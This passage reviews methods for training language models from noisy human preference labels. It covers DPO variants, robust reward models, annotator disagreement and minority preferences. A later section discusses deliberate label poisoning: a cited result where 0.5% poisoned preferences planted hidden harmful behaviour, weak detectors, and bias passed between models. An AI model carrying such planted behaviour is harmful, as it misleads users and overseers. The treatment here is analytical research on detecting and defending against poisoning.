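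It is also unclear which rDPO method *PLC-DPO* used as a baseline. Its list of baselines cites a paper on a length penalty for DPO as the source of rDPO, but elsewhere it cites Chowdhury and colleagues for the unbiased loss.

Nearly all the rest of PLC-DPO's advantage comes from UltraFeedback, where ROPO was only about a point behind. On Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, PLC-DPO was about level with DPO until the researchers flipped some of the labels. With 30% flipped, its average over three benchmarks, measured against DPO trained on the same flipped labels, rose to 72.3 on Nectar-60k and 69.5 on ORPO-mix-40k. This is better evidence that the corrections help specifically with noisy labels, though part of the rise comes from DPO getting worse. ROPO reached 69.3 and 68.7, respectively, without reversing any labels.

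The cells also differ greatly in precision. The UltraFeedback benchmark has 2,000 prompts, but Vicuna and MT-Bench have only 80 each, so their standard errors can reach 5.6 points. The average weights all cells equally, and some of PLC-DPO's largest gains on UltraFeedback-trained models were on Vicuna, at 76.9, 62.5 and 67.5.

Each cell comes from one training run. In a separate test with three seeds, DPO averaged 46.9 on UltraFeedback prompts and 41.3 on Vicuna against one of its own runs. PLC-DPO averaged 54.8 and 66.3, and ROPO averaged 55.8 and 58.5. The gains over DPO therefore hold across seeds, but which of the two best methods scores higher depends on the benchmark.

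### Why RE-PO did well in one paper and not in the other

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, adding it to the preference losses DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO. The training data did not identify the annotators. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Mistral: standard | Mistral: RE-PO | Llama 3: standard | Llama 3: RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 44.1 |
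| IPO | 30.8 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 40.1 |

RE-PO improved all eight results, by 3.4 points on average and 7.0 at most. Simple label smoothing did better than RE-PO in two cases, CPO on Mistral and SimPO on Llama 3.

*PLC-DPO* compared RE-PO with DPO on three models. RE-PO averaged 51.2 against DPO on Llama 3 8B, 48.9 on Mistral 7B and 44.0 on Qwen2.5-7B, where it lost on six of seven benchmarks. In separate runs on smaller models, it averaged 53.4 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 51.3 on Phi-2. RE-PO generally made little difference, with the poor result on Qwen2.5-7B as the exception.

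RE-PO uses raw margins, so it should differ little from DPO when the margins are small. With a starting reliability of 0.9, RE-PO's gradient weight is 75% of DPO's at a margin of −0.5 and 83% at +0.5. That is close to scaling every gradient by the same amount, which AdamW would mostly undo. If RE-PO was nearly equivalent to DPO in these runs, its scores would scatter around 50. Much of the shortfall on Qwen2.5-7B could then be due to chance, given how much DPO's own score varied with the seed.

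This doesn't explain the gains that Cao and colleagues found. Their models had already been instruction-tuned and were trained on their own responses. The models in the other comparison had only had supervised fine-tuning and were trained mostly on other models' responses. Cao and colleagues suggest that RE-PO needs a starting model with reasonable preferences, but DPO's margins all start at zero however good the model is, so a better starting model can help only through what it learns during training. If their settings also produced larger margins, RE-PO would have had more evidence about which labels were wrong.

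Tuning probably explains some of the gap as well. RE-PO's best result on Mistral used a starting reliability of 0.9 and an update rate of 0.1. Cao and colleagues tried seven other settings, changing one of these values at a time, and the median win rate was 31.1, a gain of 2.6 points over DPO instead of 7.0. They chose the best setting using the same benchmarks on which they reported its results.

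Neither paper had annotator identities for these tests, so their absence can't explain why the results differ. Each paper's own method did better than its rivals. In Cao and colleagues' test on Llama 3, rDPO and Hölder-DPO scored 37.3 and 39.3, both worse than plain DPO. Researchers usually know best how to tune the method they invented, so a rival's score in someone else's paper may depend more on how it was tuned than on the method itself.

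### Explicit reward models

There is less evidence on reward models for text than on DPO. R3M's tests of an explicit reward model, for example, used simulated robots. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* trains a reward model on text, but instead of comparing responses, each label marks whether a single response's rating is above or below a threshold.

Optimal transport is a way of matching two collections at the lowest total cost. The method, SelectiveRM, matches labels to the reward model's predictions. Let z be a fixed numerical representation of a response, so that similar responses have similar values of z. Matching label i to prediction j costs

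cost = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + loss(label i, prediction j)

SelectiveRM penalises matching a label that contradicts the predictions for similar responses. It matches only a fixed share of the data, chosen to minimise the total penalty, then trains the reward model on the matches and leaves the rest out of that update. Like ROPO, it can discard a suspect label but not reverse it, and it needs an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

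The researchers flipped 20% of the training labels in three datasets and trained a small network on representations from a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows the share of variance in the unflipped test labels that each version explained. The best alternative was ILDE, a general method for learning from noisy labels.

| Version | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
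| Standard training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| ILDE | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM without the similarity term | 0.279 | 0.450 | 0.751 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

SelectiveRM did much better than standard training but only slightly better than ILDE, and the paper reports no variation across seeds. The strong scores in the third row are puzzling because, without the similarity term, nothing in the cost connects a response to its own label. As described, that version should have no way of learning which responses are good. Its scores suggest that the implementation includes something the paper doesn't describe, or that tuning selected favourable runs.

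The researchers also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two language models with reinforcement learning. They measured how often the language models refused harmful requests, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the standard reward model with SelectiveRM raised the safety score from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, from 0.217 to 0.268 on a toxicity test and from 0.658 to 0.684 on a collection of jailbreak prompts. The gains for LLaMA2-7B ranged from 0.012 to 0.036. Scores improved in all six comparisons, but the training lasted only 20 steps, and with 2,000 prompts, the HarmBench gain for Qwen could be due to chance.

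The same paper uses Cleanlab, a tool for finding mislabelled data, to estimate noise in public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, a dataset built from votes on Reddit. The last two figures are probably not error rates. The count for HH-RLHF is 321,600 responses, twice the number of comparisons in its training set, which suggests that the researchers treated every winner as good and every loser as bad. But a good response can lose to a better one, and the tool would then flag it even though the annotator made no mistake.

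Annotators' grades, such as "slightly better" or "much better", offer another way to limit the damage from wrong labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the range of reward differences into intervals, one for each grade, and learns the boundaries from the data, whereas earlier methods set margins by hand. On held-out data, the predicted grade was within one level of the annotator's about 85% of the time.

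One of their losses adds a logistic penalty for each boundary that the reward difference falls on the wrong side of. With three grades in each direction and a tie, there are six boundaries. If an annotator reverses a "slightly better" label, only the penalties for the two boundaries around the tie push the reward difference in the wrong direction, and the other four still push it in the right one. If the annotator reverses a "much better" label, all six push it in the wrong direction. The grades therefore limit the harm from errors on close calls but not from errors on clear-cut comparisons, since each penalty is an ordinary logistic loss with no cap. A robust likelihood could address those errors in a graded model too.

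### Limits of random flips and reward-model judges

Random flips are convenient because the experimenter knows which labels were flipped, but they are equally common on easy and hard comparisons. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also considers errors concentrated on close pairs, as in Bukharin and colleagues' simulations with a temperature. At a temperature of 2, the label is wrong 44% of the time when the true reward difference is 0.5 and 12% of the time when it is 4. By comparison, a test with 20% random flips has fewer errors on close pairs and more on clear ones, which makes the errors easier to detect than they would be if annotators mostly made mistakes on hard comparisons.

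Random flips also have no pattern for a model to learn. In the test by Luo and colleagues, DPO's drop in performance looks largely like the effect of a shorter training run, which a user could make up for by training longer. If the labels were consistently biased, more training would make the model worse. A method that passes the random-flip test by speeding up training could therefore fail badly on such labels.

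The choice of judge also matters, because Skywork-Reward-V2 is itself trained on preferences and has its own biases. *PLC-DPO* repeated part of its comparison on Qwen2.5-7B with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, using 200 prompts from AlpacaEval 2 and all 80 from Vicuna.

| Method and benchmark | Skywork | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 61.4 | 56.8 |
| ROPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 58.9 | 56.5 |
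| PLC-DPO, Vicuna | 76.9 | 61.3 |
| ROPO, Vicuna | 71.9 | 55.0 |

Both methods still beat DPO, but by smaller margins. On Vicuna, PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO fell from 27 points to 11. On AlpacaEval 2, its lead over ROPO almost disappeared, though the Claude test used only a quarter of the prompts.

*PLC-DPO* also used Skywork, an independent reward model, both to test its flip weights and to measure win rates. The flip weights predicted where Skywork's scores conflicted with the dataset's labels. If PLC-DPO tends to reverse those labels, Skywork will probably score the resulting answers higher, whether or not the labels were wrong. A fairer test would have people recheck the flagged labels and use a different judge for the trained model's answers.

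## Genuine disagreement, shared bias and deliberate mislabelling

Robust methods treat a label as probably wrong when it conflicts with the reward model's prediction. This fails when annotators want different things, when most of them make the same mistake, or when someone chooses which labels to falsify. In each case, the labels can look just like those from a reliable majority and a careless minority, so a better likelihood or penalty can't solve the problem alone.

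### A minority that prefers short answers

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comparisons, the two responses differ only in length. Eighty percent of the annotators always choose the longer response, the other twenty percent always choose the shorter one, and nobody makes a mistake.

The plain Bradley–Terry model fits a reward difference of log(80/20), or 1.39, in favour of the longer response, so the 200 labels for the shorter one have a margin of −1.39. With an assumed error rate of 10%, the shared-rate likelihood raises the difference to 1.95 and gives each of those labels a 44% chance of being flipped. With an assumed rate of 20%, the difference has no finite value and all 200 labels count as flips. PLC-DPO treats these labels just as severely. If these comparisons were the whole dataset, every minority label would have a standardised margin of exactly −2, however small the raw margins were.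 At the published settings, with equal starting weights, each would then get a flip weight above 0.99.

Knowing who gave each label makes the problem worse here. Crowd-BT can fit the data perfectly by giving the majority a reliability of 1 and the minority a reliability of 0, and it then counts the 200 labels as votes for the longer response. If length instead decided only a quarter of the comparisons and the minority agreed with everyone else on the rest, the minority's estimated reliability would be about 0.75. By the earlier measure of information, their labels would count a quarter as much as a perfect annotator's, even on questions of fact where they are as accurate as anyone.

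The same 800 and 200 labels could also come from people who all prefer the longer response and slip 20% of the time. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't separate these explanations. They describe each comparison by three numbers. The average preference μ runs from −1 to 1, τ measures lasting disagreement between people, and α is the share of answers that would have been a tie or an abstention if the interface had allowed it. The labels determine only μ. Any values of τ and α fit equally well as long as

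α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

In the example, μ is 0.6. If α is zero, τ can be anything from 0, where everyone makes random errors, to 0.64, where a fixed minority always disagrees. More labels of the same kind don't narrow this range.

### What happens to minority votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the main argument for keeping minority labels. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot asks its users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority a little but harms the low-income students a lot.

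A comparison records which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always use such data to rank responses by average benefit, even with unlimited comparisons. They also prove that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average win rate against the others.

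Robust training can remove the influence that Borda count gives a minority. Suppose there are six responses, A to F, and 80% of annotators rank A first and B second, while the other 20% rank B first and A last. Everyone agrees on the order of the other four. A wins 80% of its comparisons and B wins 84%, so the plain model ranks B highest. The shared-rate likelihood with an assumed error rate of 20% ranks A highest, because flips at that rate can account for every vote against A. The 20% minority then gets the response it ranked last, although every annotator ranked B first or second.

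Some researchers want models to follow the majority's preferences. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which covers the training of image generators, groups mistakes and subjective dissent together as "minority preferences" and corrects for both to match the general public's taste. This is a reasonable aim for a product that gives everyone the same output, but it is a choice to serve the majority, and the labels of people who disagree with the majority are not errors.

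### How much disagreement is error

For *Diverging Preferences*, three researchers examined 50 comparisons from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, on which annotators had clearly disagreed. The researchers marked the likely causes of each disagreement, which could have more than one.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
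| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the categories describe how the responses differed, and nobody asked the annotators for their reasons. A disagreement categorised as verbosity could also come from an annotator who skimmed the long answer and missed its best point.

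The last row is easy to misread because it counts faults in the responses, such as invented facts, rather than annotators' mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which argues for preserving variation between annotators, reports that annotation error explains fewer than 25% of the disagreements in these two datasets. If that figure comes from the last row, it doesn't measure annotation error.

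For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic online comments, annotators reviewed their own disagreements and attributed between 2% and 21% of them to error, depending on the question. Many of the others were compatible answers, and most of the rest were subjective. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) looks at hate-speech labels for which annotators had highlighted the words that decided their choice. The average overlap between two annotators' highlights was 0.586 when they chose different labels and 0.568 when they chose the same one. So the dissenters had evidently read the same words, though they may still have misunderstood the label definitions. Error is common enough in these studies to matter, but it isn't the main source of disagreement. Neither study covers preference data, where the share of disagreements due to error could be higher or lower.

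### Detecting divided opinions

*Diverging Preferences* tested whether small predicted reward differences, which indicate low confidence, identify comparisons on which people strongly disagree. Bradley–Terry models had an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. A dissenting label on a matter of taste can therefore have as negative a margin as an accidental mislabel on an obvious comparison.

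A distributional reward model predicts a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. In the same tests, models that predicted a mean and a variance reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and one that predicted the spread of annotators' ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These models learned from several people's labels for each comparison, which most datasets lack.

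Siththaranjan and colleagues trained distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each response, on ordinary single labels from HH-RLHF. Annotators had judged some of those comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and the released labels mix the two, so some of the apparent noise in HH-RLHF may come from conflicting instructions. On jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. The rate was 13.4% for a distributional model that scored each response near the bottom of its predicted range, though its accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower. Random noise also widens the predicted range, so a wide range shows that labels conflict but not why.

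PLC-DPO's tie state is another possible signal. *PLC-DPO* takes a model trained on UltraFeedback, applies it to MultiPref without further training, and compares the average tie weight with the human votes.

| Human votes | Comparisons | Average tie weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,413 | 0.081 |
| Divided | 4,774 | 0.090 |
| Mostly ties | 1,274 | 0.100 |

The averages are in the right order, and with so many comparisons the differences are not due to chance, but they are tiny. Going from unanimous to divided votes moves less than a hundredth of the total weight. The printed table gives the relative change as −1.6%, but the averages imply +11%. The tie weight depends only on the size of the standardised margin, so it can't distinguish annotators who are split into two opposed groups from annotators who are indifferent.

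### Fitting several rewards

If a dataset records which annotator gave each label, a model can learn more than one reward. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called PREC, in which users mark short clips of a robot's movement as good or bad. PREC assigns each user to the group whose reward best explains all of that user's labels, retrains each group's reward, and repeats. Users outside a group keep a small weight in its training, so that a small group's reward doesn't overfit.

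A few labels can give strong evidence of which group an annotator belongs to. In the example with long and short answers, suppose the first group's reward gives the longer response an 80% chance of winning and the second group's reward gives the shorter response the same chance. If 20% of annotators belong to the second group, one label for a shorter response raises the probability that its annotator belongs to that group from 20% to 50%. Three such labels from the same annotator raise it to 94%.

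Kim, Lee and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated robots, with 30 simulated users who each gave 50 or 100 labels. They measured how well it separated groups of users with the silhouette score, where 1 is best. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative 0.27, but with two groups the scores were nearly equal, at 0.64 and 0.62. Robots trained with three or five rewards also served users better, on average and among the worst-off 30%, than robots trained with one shared reward or a separate reward per user. This largely held when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

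The benefit was uneven, however. On a 0-to-1 scale of how well a robot matched a user's taste, the worst-off 30% of users averaged 0.57 for the HalfCheetah robot. For Ant they averaged only 0.17, compared with 0.47 across all users.

PREC has no reliability weights and relies on pooling similar users to average out their errors. Even if one added an error rate to each group's likelihood, a group whose members share a mistake or lie in the same way would get its own reward as readily as a group with unusual taste. The practitioner also has to choose the number of groups.

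### When most annotators make the same mistake

Now suppose the 80% choose the longer response because it sounds confident, and the 20% check the facts and choose a shorter, correct one. The data are again 800 labels against 200, so the reward model learns to favour length and the careful labels look wrong. One could argue for serving both groups when they differed in taste, but here the minority is right.

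*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates systematic from random variation because a model can learn only the systematic kind. But a model can also learn systematic mistakes. *PLC-DPO* acknowledges that its margins may mislead when the trained model and its reference share such errors. For example, if both are biased towards long answers, an AI judge with the same bias would confirm the wrong flags.

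In the length-based test from *Learning Where It Matters*, Dr. DPO was less accurate than plain DPO at flip rates of 20% and above. GAPO, which has no explicit model of label errors, declined gradually and remained the most accurate. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, every method also failed when flips depended on features.

### An error rate that depends on the comparison

Xu and colleagues model such errors explicitly in a method called FA-DPO, for flipping-aware DPO. It uses the shared-rate likelihood with a separate error rate for each comparison:

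eᵢ = σ(ω₀ + ω · hᵢ)

The vector h contains features of the two responses, and training estimates the coefficients ω. For length, the features are the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference in their lengths. FA-DPO also uses the average and absolute difference of the responses' log-probabilities under the language model, and of their implicit rewards. After a warm-up, it alternates between updating ω and updating the language model. If long answers tire annotators, the error rate can rise with length, and when it exceeds 50%, the gradient pushes the language model towards the response labelled as worse.

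None of these features changes when the winner and loser swap places, so the error rate can depend on how much the lengths differ but not on whether the longer response won. Suppose annotators always choose the longer of two very unequal responses, although the longer one is better only half the time. At best, FA-DPO could give all these labels an error rate of 50% and so ignore them. But the likelihood is higher with a reward that rises steeply with length and an error rate of zero, because every label then has a probability near 1 instead of 0.5.

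Features that recorded which response won wouldn't distinguish between the explanations in this table either. If 80% of labels favour the longer response, each explanation fits them equally well.

| True probability of preferring the longer response | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0% |
| 98% | 18.75% |
| 10% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 100% |

Choosing between the rows requires an assumption about length, for example that it affects annotators' errors but not the true reward. FA-DPO doesn't enforce this assumption, and a language model can easily infer a response's length. The assumption is also a value judgement. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, and some of those annotators presumably wanted longer answers.

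Xu and colleagues prove two theorems about FA-DPO. The first shows that training on the flipped labels has the same optimum as training on clean ones if the error rates are right, and the second shows that the estimate of ω converges quickly if the reward is right. Neither covers learning both at once, which the method has to do. For the second theorem, Xu and colleagues also wrongly treat the update of ω as convex logistic regression. When σ(m) lies strictly between 0 and 1, the loss varies with the error score but never exceeds a fixed limit. No convex function on the whole line behaves this way, so fast convergence requires further conditions.

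In their experiments, they created a random rule that used features like these to give each comparison a flip probability, and they flipped every comparison with a probability above 80%. They gave FA-DPO only the length features so that its model of the errors would be imperfect. The table shows accuracy on clean test comparisons after training with 40% of the labels flipped.

| Model and data | DPO | Best rival | FA-DPO |
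|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH-Golden | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |

The gains are very large because the rule confines the added flips to well-defined groups of examples. The language model can learn what people prefer from the other examples and then detect that the flipped labels contradict it. The warm-up helps with this, and removing it lowered accuracy on HH-Golden with 20% of labels flipped from 98.6% to 85.0%. The flips also didn't depend on which response was longer, so they didn't consistently reward length. FA-DPO can evidently find groups of bad labels that its features describe, but these tests don't show that it can remove a bias that most annotators share.

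### Labels that someone falsifies on purpose

Annotators may give false labels without malice, to help the response they like best come first. In the example with six responses, the 80% who like A best could do this by lying about B and C. If half of them claimed to prefer C to B, B's win rate would fall from 84% to 76%, and A would come first with 80%. The lies would be hard to spot, because 40% of the labels comparing B and C would favour C, as if the two were close in quality. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count gives annotators an incentive to lie in this way.

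*SAFER* (2025), which studies safety features inside reward models, criticises the field for researching the damage from deliberate sabotage much more than its detection. It also cites a study in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant hidden harmful behaviour in models trained with DPO. Tests of robust methods usually pose a very different problem, because they flip 10% to 40% of the labels at random.

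False labels can be a small share of the dataset but a majority on one topic. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comparisons concern a rare topic, and 60 of those have false labels. Only 0.6% of all labels are false, but the model learns the false preference and the 40 honest labels end up with negative margins. A sparsity penalty favours this outcome because it requires 40 corrections, while learning the true preference requires 60. Annotator records may not help much either. Someone who labels 190 comparisons honestly and gives ten deliberately false labels would have a reliability of about 0.95, so RE-PO would give those ten labels more weight than similar labels from a less careful annotator.

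*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tests detectors on poisoned preferences between images. The researchers set each detector to flag 5% of clean pairs. The better of two reward-based detectors caught 8.6% of the poisoned pairs. If 100 pairs in 10,000 were poisoned, it would find about nine of them and wrongly flag 495 clean ones. The other detector looked for low margins, the evidence that most robust likelihoods rely on, and caught 4.5%, no better than flagging pairs at random. Its AUROC was 0.67, so poisoned pairs tended to have lower margins, but few were among the lowest. Detection rates might differ for text preferences.

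The effect of poisoned labels can also spread from one model to another. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* (2026) describes a method in which a small model learns from human labels and then labels data for a larger one. When the human labels contained a deliberate harmful slant, the small model learned it and passed it on to the larger model, which never saw the original labels.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) says the literature lacks defences against targeted attacks on fixed datasets, and proposes versions of DPO that withstand a limited number of label flips. It classifies Mandal and colleagues' work as addressing random noise, although their guarantee covers arbitrary corruption. That guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, so the gap remains for them.

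### Evidence from outside the labels

More evidence can help determine which explanation applies. The table shows what we would expect if a fifth of the labels disagreed with the rest.

| Source of the 20% | Same person, asked again | Experts who check the facts | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Often changes | Side with the 80% | Often don't fit the label |
| Different taste | Stays the same | Also divided | Describe a taste |
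| Care, where the 80% share a bias | Stays the same | Side with the 20% | Point to a fault one can check |
| Deliberate lies | Stays the same | Side with the 80% | May be invented |

Repeat labels are the cheapest test for random slips. Saravanan and colleagues show that τ/2 equals the rate at which two people disagree minus the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. In the example with long and short answers, two randomly chosen annotators disagree 32% of the time, whether the cause is taste or slips. When asked again, annotators would change their answers 32% of the time if the cause is slips and never if it is taste, so thirty repeats pooled across similar comparisons would produce either about ten changes or none.

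The rate at which people change their own judgements and the rate at which labellers disagree with each other must come from the same comparisons. Combining the 32% of judgements that changed after three days with the 19% disagreement between MT-Bench labellers gives a negative τ, which is impossible. People must also have forgotten their first answer by the time they judge a comparison again. Giving labellers an option to abstain measures α directly.

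Estimating τ separately for each comparison would take far too many labels. To be 95% sure of classifying one comparison correctly when τ and α are at least 0.13 from the cutoffs, Saravanan and colleagues' bounds require about 9,000 repeated pairs and 36,000 single labels. Their simulations needed far fewer (at most 64 repeats and 512 single labels per comparison), but all the data were synthetic.

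Repeated labelling can't separate taste from a shared bias, because both are stable. Expert relabelling can separate them if the experts don't share the bias, and it works best where there are facts to check. The relabelled sample has to include labels with positive margins, because reviewing only flagged labels would miss any bias the reward model has learned.

Written reasons take longer to collect, but they show a reviewer what an annotator noticed. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) finds that annotators' labels and explanations follow stable personal habits in two language-understanding datasets. Some of those habits concern only writing style, such as length and quotation, so consistent explanations don't prove good judgement.

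*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) instead uses mouse tracking to record which parts of the prompt and responses annotators read. The paper suggests this could help separate differences of opinion from low confidence and careless work. If an annotator skipped one of the responses, their label deserves less trust whatever its reward margin, and mouse tracking can detect the skip without using the reward model.
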